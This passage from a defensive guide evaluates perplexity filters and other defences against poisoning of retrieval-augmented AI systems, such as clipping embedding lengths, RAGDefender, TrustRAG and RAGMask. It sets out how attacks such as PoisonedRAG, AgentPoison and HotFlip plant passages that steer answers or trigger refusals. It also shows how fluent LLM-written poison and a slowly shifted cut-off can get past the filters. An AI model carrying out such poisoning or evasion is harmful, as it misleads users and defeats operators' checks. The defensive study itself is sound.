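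Results for the different types of passage shouldn't be averaged together. A filter that catches all 50 token-optimised passages and 5 of the 100 ordinary LLM-written ones has a combined detection rate of 37%. Adding 50 more token-optimised passages to the test would raise that rate to 52.5% without any change to the filter.

The most useful measurement is the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer, with and without the filter. For example, LLM-written poison might steer 60 of 100 answers without the filter and 57 with it, while the filter removes 2.5% of the clean passages that users fetch. The operator can then compare the three wrong answers prevented per 100 attacked questions with the good answers lost on all other questions.

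## What to do with flagged passages, and what the filter adds to other defences

The harm from a false positive depends on what the system does with a flagged passage. The table lists five possible actions and a false positive rate that would probably be acceptable for each. These rates are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Action | What a false positive costs | Rate it can bear |
|---|---|---|
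| Delete from the collection | The passage, for every future question | 0.01% or less |
| Hold for review | A delay and a reviewer's time | 0.1% to 1%, depending on staff |
| Leave out of one answer and fetch a replacement | A worse answer if no other passage has the information | 1% to 2.5% |
| Rank down | The same, but less often | 2.5% to 5% |
| Log only | Almost nothing | 5% or more |

The best way to start is to log flagged passages without blocking them. A few weeks of logs show how often the filter flags each kind of document, before it can block passages that users need. The logs also help after an attack, because the operator can look up what else came from the same source.

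### Removing and replacing

If a filter flags 2.5% of clean passages independently, about 12% of questions lose at least one of their five passages. Fetching replacements makes up for most of these losses and matters even more during an attack.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes an attack called AgentPoison, which makes a system refuse to answer. The attacker optimises a short string of tokens, the trigger, and plants passages that contain both the trigger and an instruction to refuse. When a question includes the trigger, the system fetches those passages and replies "I don't know". The table shows how often the attack worked and what share of the poisoned passages a Llama 2 perplexity filter missed.

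| Collection | Refusals, no filter | Refusals, with filter | Poison missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 57% | 0% |
| MS MARCO | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| BoolQ | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| SQuAD | 100% | 64% | 0% |

On four collections the filter caught all the poison, yet the system still refused to answer between 40% and 86% of the questions. The poison may have filled all five places, so removing it left the answering model with nothing to read. Or the system may have fetched irrelevant replacements because the trigger in the question distorted the search. The filter's 7% false positive rate on HotpotQA favours the second explanation, since there must have been some clean passages for it to flag. Either way, a refusal attack still succeeds if the filter removes the poison and nothing useful replaces it.

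The operator should therefore fetch more passages than the model needs, filter the replacements too, and limit the number of extra searches. Without a limit, an attacker could plant hundreds of gibberish passages to slow the system down.

A removal rule can also make false positives unavoidable. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) proposes RAGDefender, a defence that runs after retrieval and needs little computation. It divides the retrieved passages into two clusters, uses the size of one to estimate how many passages are poison, and removes that many of the passages that most resemble each other. In one test with four times as many poison passages as legitimate ones, it cut attack success from 89% to 2%. But each cluster has at least one member, so the rule as written removes at least one passage for every question, even when none is poison. With five clean passages, the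 false positive rate is at least 20%.

### Ranking down by degrees

The version of ranking down described earlier puts every flagged passage below all the unflagged ones. A gentler version subtracts a penalty from the passage's similarity score, for example 0.05 for each unit by which its average NLL exceeds the cut-off. With that penalty, a code file one unit over would drop from 0.80 to 0.75 and might stay in the top five, while gibberish four units over would drop from 0.80 to 0.60 and probably fall out.

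*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind, but bases it on the retriever instead of on perplexity. It randomly drops tokens from each passage, or switches off parts of the retriever, and measures how the gradient of the similarity score changes. Optimised passages often score high because of a few tokens, so their gradients tend to be less stable. The penalty applies mainly to passages with high similarity scores, since the others wouldn't reach the model anyway. It leaves the text unchanged. Poisoned passages still reached the top 50 for about 30% of questions on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, so a penalty reduces exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

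### How much a reviewer can read

Holding flagged passages for review prevents permanent losses only if someone reads them. Suppose a company adds 20,000 passages a week and a reviewer needs two minutes for each flagged one.

| False positive rate | Clean passages to read per week | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 500 | 16.7 hours |
| 1% | 200 | 6.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 20 | 40 minutes |

The operator can also choose the cut-off according to the time available for review. Four hours a week is enough to read 120 passages, or 0.6% of the new text, so the cut-off should be the 99.4th percentile. The first pass over an existing collection takes much longer. If the filter flags 2.5% of clean passages, a collection the size of Natural Questions would produce 67,037 of them to read, which is more than a year's full-time work.

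If an attacker plants five gibberish passages in a week, they make up 4% of the 125 passages in the queue of the reviewer with four hours. Most weeks will have no poisoned passages, and after months of reading parts lists a reviewer may start approving everything. Adding two or three known gibberish passages to the queue each week would show whether this has happened. Sorting the queue with the highest perplexity first also helps, because HotFlip's output should appear near the top.

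Reviewers can recognise gibberish in a few seconds, but to catch a fluent poisoned passage they have to check its facts, which takes much longer than two minutes. They may also see no reason to check, and Qian's annotators often saw none.

### Ready-made tools

Several tools check for gibberish, though most were not built for document collections. Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner* is part of LLM Guard, a set of checks for systems that use language models. One version scans users' prompts and another scans the model's replies. Both use madhurjindal's *autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457*, an English text classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Like the other gibberish classifiers described earlier, it doesn't produce a perplexity score.

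Guardrails AI's *gibberish text* (2024) is a check on model output that also uses a pre-trained model. In an example from Guardrails AI, it scores each sentence separately and raises an error if one fails. That makes sense for a chatbot's reply, but in a program that indexes documents, if a single parts list failed the check, an unhandled error could stop the whole run. Scoring sentences separately also gives long documents more chances to fail, as scoring by windows does.

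Appen, which collects data from paid contributors, offers a check for the short texts they type.

| Tool | Built for | Cut-off | Change for fewer flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Prompts and model replies | Adjustable | Raise it |
| Guardrails AI | Model replies | 0.5 in the example | Test on clean text |
| Appen | Short texts from contributors | 0.50 by default | Lower it |
| OxideShield | Retrieved documents | Perplexity variance of 3.0 by default | Raise it |

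The cut-offs for Protect AI and Appen work in opposite directions, so copying a "strict" value from one to the other could produce a lenient filter.

The documentation also describes false positives similar to a perplexity filter's. Protect AI warns that its classifier sometimes labels valid text "mild gibberish", and suggests raising the cut-off or changing which labels count as gibberish. Appen recommends a more lenient setting when contributors mostly type brand names, such as "issuu", and generally prefers missing some gibberish to losing useful data. Its check classifies a text as gibberish even if only part of it is. This would help catch passages that mix gibberish with normal text, but might also flag an ordinary email that contains a serial number.

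None of these defaults replaces testing on the operator's own documents. OxideShield's guard is the only one of the four designed for retrieval, but its default is ambiguous, as noted earlier.

### What to monitor after launch

The documents change over time while the scoring model stays fixed. For example, new products may have unfamiliar names, a department may switch file formats, or the company may buy another firm and import its manuals. The operator can detect most of these changes by tracking a few numbers each week.

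| Measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of new passages flagged, by source and type | A new kind of document, or an attack |
| Share of fetched passages flagged | Users are asking about different documents |
| Questions left with fewer than five passages | The search for replacements isn't working |
| Share of flags that reviewers overturn | The cut-off is wrong for some type of document |
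| Scores of 100 fixed test passages | Someone has changed the software or the scoring model |
| Passages without a score | Very short or damaged files are getting through unchecked |

With 20,000 new passages a week and a flag rate of 2.5%, the filter should flag about 500 a week. If the passages were independent, chance alone would rarely take the count outside 435 to 565. Real counts will vary more, because one badly scanned manual can produce dozens of flagged passages. The operator should therefore learn the usual range from several normal weeks.

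The fixed test passages help to explain a shift. If their scores have changed, the cause is in the software. If they haven't, the incoming text has changed, and someone should read a sample of the flagged passages before changing the cut-off.

The operator should recalibrate the cut-off after any change to the scoring model, its tokenizer, the way the system extracts text or the length of its passages. The operator should also recalibrate after adding a large new source or another language, or after a lasting shift in the flag rate. But automatic recalibration on recent documents is risky, because an attacker could post odd but harmless text for months, wait for the cut-off to rise, and then add poisoned passages. The operator can make this much harder by reading the highest-scoring passages before they enter the new sample.

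### Clipping long vectors

Embedding-norm clipping is an alternative defence against token-optimised passages, and it doesn't depend on how the text reads. When a retriever scores passages by inner product, the score depends on the lengths of the question and passage vectors and the angle between them. One passage's vector can't point in the direction of many unrelated questions at once, so optimisation tends to make it very long. Clipping shortens any passage vector that exceeds a chosen length to that length, without changing its direction.

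For example, suppose a question's vector has length 1. A poison passage with vector length 3 and cosine similarity 0.4 to the question scores 1.2, ahead of a clean passage with length 1.6 and similarity 0.6, which scores 0.96. Clipping vector lengths at 1.75 lowers the poison passage's score to 0.70 and leaves the clean passage's score unchanged.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with Contriever on Natural Questions. Without clipping or an attack, top-20 retrieval accuracy was 56.7%. The table shows how much each limit reduced accuracy.

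| Maximum length | Attack success | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.4% | 0 |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 4.3 |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 4.1 |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 4.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.0% | 6.9 |

Clipping vector lengths at 1.75 almost eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy to 53.4%, with or without an attack. If each question has one right passage, a perplexity filter with a 2.5% false positive rate would lower accuracy by about 1.4 points. GPT-2 perplexity also separated the poisoned passages from clean text almost perfectly, so filtering seems to stop this attack with less loss of accuracy. Clipping could still help against optimised passages that an attacker has made more fluent, if they rely on long vectors.

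Many retrievers use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so clipping adds nothing to them. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Phantom, which makes a system refuse any question containing a chosen word, succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions queries with the inner product and 0% with cosine similarity. PoisonedRAG's black-box attack succeeded on 63% with the inner product and 61% with cosine similarity. Its passages are each written for a single question, so their vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's and don't need to be long.

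### The perplexity baseline in the RAGPart study

*RAGPart & RAGMask* compares its two defences with a GPT-2 perplexity check. The attacker chooses documents that are irrelevant to a question and alters them so that the retriever will fetch them. Three of the attacks add HotFlip tokens in one place, HotFlip tokens throughout the document, or the question itself. In the fourth, AdvRAGgen, a trained language model rewrites the document. The paper reports an average perplexity of 143 for clean documents in both collections, which is doubtful for the reason given earlier.

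| Collection and retriever | HotFlip | HotFlip, spread out | Question added | AdvRAGgen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 989 | 1,827 | 119 | 74 |
| Natural Questions, ANCE | 5,726 | 12,021 | 119 | 74 |
| Natural Questions, Multilingual E5 | 113 | 392 | 119 | 74 |
| Natural Questions, GTE Large | 224 | 447 | 119 | 74 |
| FiQA, Contriever | 274 | 631 | 100 | 53 |
| FiQA, ANCE | 466 | 1,095 | 100 | 53 |
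| FiQA, Multilingual E5 | 86 | 252 | 100 | 53 |
| FiQA, GTE Large | 113 | 303 | 100 | 53 |

As expected, the readable attacks always score below the clean average of 143. The study describes perplexity as effective against gradient-based attacks, but three of the eight HotFlip averages are also below 143. Averages can't give a detection rate, but these three suggest that a normal cut-off would miss many of the passages. The perplexity of HotFlip passages therefore depends on the retriever under attack as well as the method, so the near-perfect result for Contriever may not apply to newer retrievers.

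Spreading the tokens out raised the average in all eight cases. An isolated odd token is hard to predict and makes the ordinary words after it harder to predict too. An attacker who scatters tokens to avoid a windowed filter may therefore make the passage easier to catch with a single score for the whole text.

RAGPart divides a document into fragments and averages their vectors, so a few poisoned fragments have less influence. RAGMask hides short stretches of a document one at a time and discards any whose removal sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question. Both also worked against the readable attacks in the study, because they don't depend on fluency. But the researchers accept that neither can stop a false statement directly on the subject, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", which a perplexity filter also misses.

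### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues found that perplexity filtering had a negligible effect on most of the 13 attacks they tested. On Natural Questions, it never lowered attack success by more than two percentage points. The table compares perplexity filtering with two other defences. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage and combines them. TrustRAG removes clusters of similar passages and asks the model to use its own knowledge as well.

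| Attack | No defence | Perplexity | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 60% | 31% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 63% | 28% | 6% |
| AGGD | 51% | 50% | 23% | 4% |
| Planted instruction to give the false answer | 94% | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| LLM-written text that prompts a refusal | 87% | 88% | 11% | 1% |

The cut-off probably explains part of the poor result. Zhang and colleagues don't report its value, but the false positive rate was 0.00 for every attack on Natural Questions, so the cut-off must have been very lenient. A filter allowed to flag 2.5% of clean text might have caught more of the passages with optimised openings, but it would still have missed most of the fluent ones.

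AGGD's results also show that catching only some of the poisoned passages can do little to reduce attack success. The benchmark's reported miss rate of zero on Natural Questions conflicts with its detection accuracy of only 46%. If the accuracy figure is correct, the filter caught about a third of the poisoned passages, and attack success fell by only one point because enough of them remained.

Perplexity filtering did better on some other collections. On HotpotQA, it cut the success rate of BadRAG, another trigger attack that optimises tokens, from 30% to 1%. So "negligible" is a fair description for readable attacks, but not for all optimised ones.

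TrustRAG was by far the best defence here, but it can flag clean passages and reduce accuracy. In the black-box PoisonedRAG test, on the version of Natural Questions with five extra correct texts per question, it flagged 94% of the clean passages. Only 71% of its answers were correct, compared with 98% for an undefended system without an attack. The extra texts probably caused this. GPT-4o-mini wrote them all to support the same answer, and each began with the target question, so they formed the kind of cluster that TrustRAG flags.

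### When two filters miss the same poison

Suppose one filter misses 40 of 100 poisoned passages and another misses 30. If their errors are independent, about 12 passages get past both. If the first filter also misses all 30 that the second misses, 30 get past both, and the first filter adds only false positives.

Two filters' errors tend to overlap because some poison is hard for both to detect. For example, a test set might contain 50 gibberish and 50 fluent poisoned passages. The first filter misses 5% of the gibberish and 95% of the fluent passages, and the second misses 10% and 90%. Even if their errors are independent within each type, 0.5% of the gibberish and 85.5% of the fluent passages get past both filters, or 43% of all the poison. Multiplying the filters' overall miss rates, which are 50% each, would give only 25%.

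The perplexity filter's added value is the amount of poison it catches that every other check misses. The operator can measure this by running all the checks on the same test passages and counting separately for each type of poison. The filter is likely to add little to RAGMask or ProGRank, which also work best when a few tokens account for a passage's high similarity. RAGuard's similarity test adds more to a perplexity filter because it can catch fluent passages that repeat the question.

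Clustering checks such as RAGDefender rely on planted passages resembling each other, so they may miss a single gibberish passage that a perplexity filter could catch. The clustering check should run on all the fetched passages before either filter removes any. If the perplexity filter first removes four of five similar poison passages, the fifth has nothing left to cluster with.

### Whether to keep the filter

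The filter takes little compute. By the earlier estimates, GPT-2 could score 20,000 new passages in about five seconds. The filter also needs no labelled examples of poisoned passages, only a clean sample from the operator's own collection. It can remove much of the gibberish that published attack code produces, which is useful when outsiders can add documents and the retriever is an open model.

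However, the filter can also remove code, parts lists and other documents that users need, even when there is no attack. It can also give false assurance. A month without a confirmed poison passage could mean that nobody attacked, or that every attacker evaded the filter by using a language model to write the text. Managers who see the filter listed as active on a security report may then postpone controlling who can edit the collection, or checking important answers against several independent sources.

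For most systems that accept outside documents, the filter is probably worth running as documents enter the collection, with a high cut-off and a person reading what it flags. If only a few trusted employees can add text, or the system searches by keyword, logging the scores is enough.
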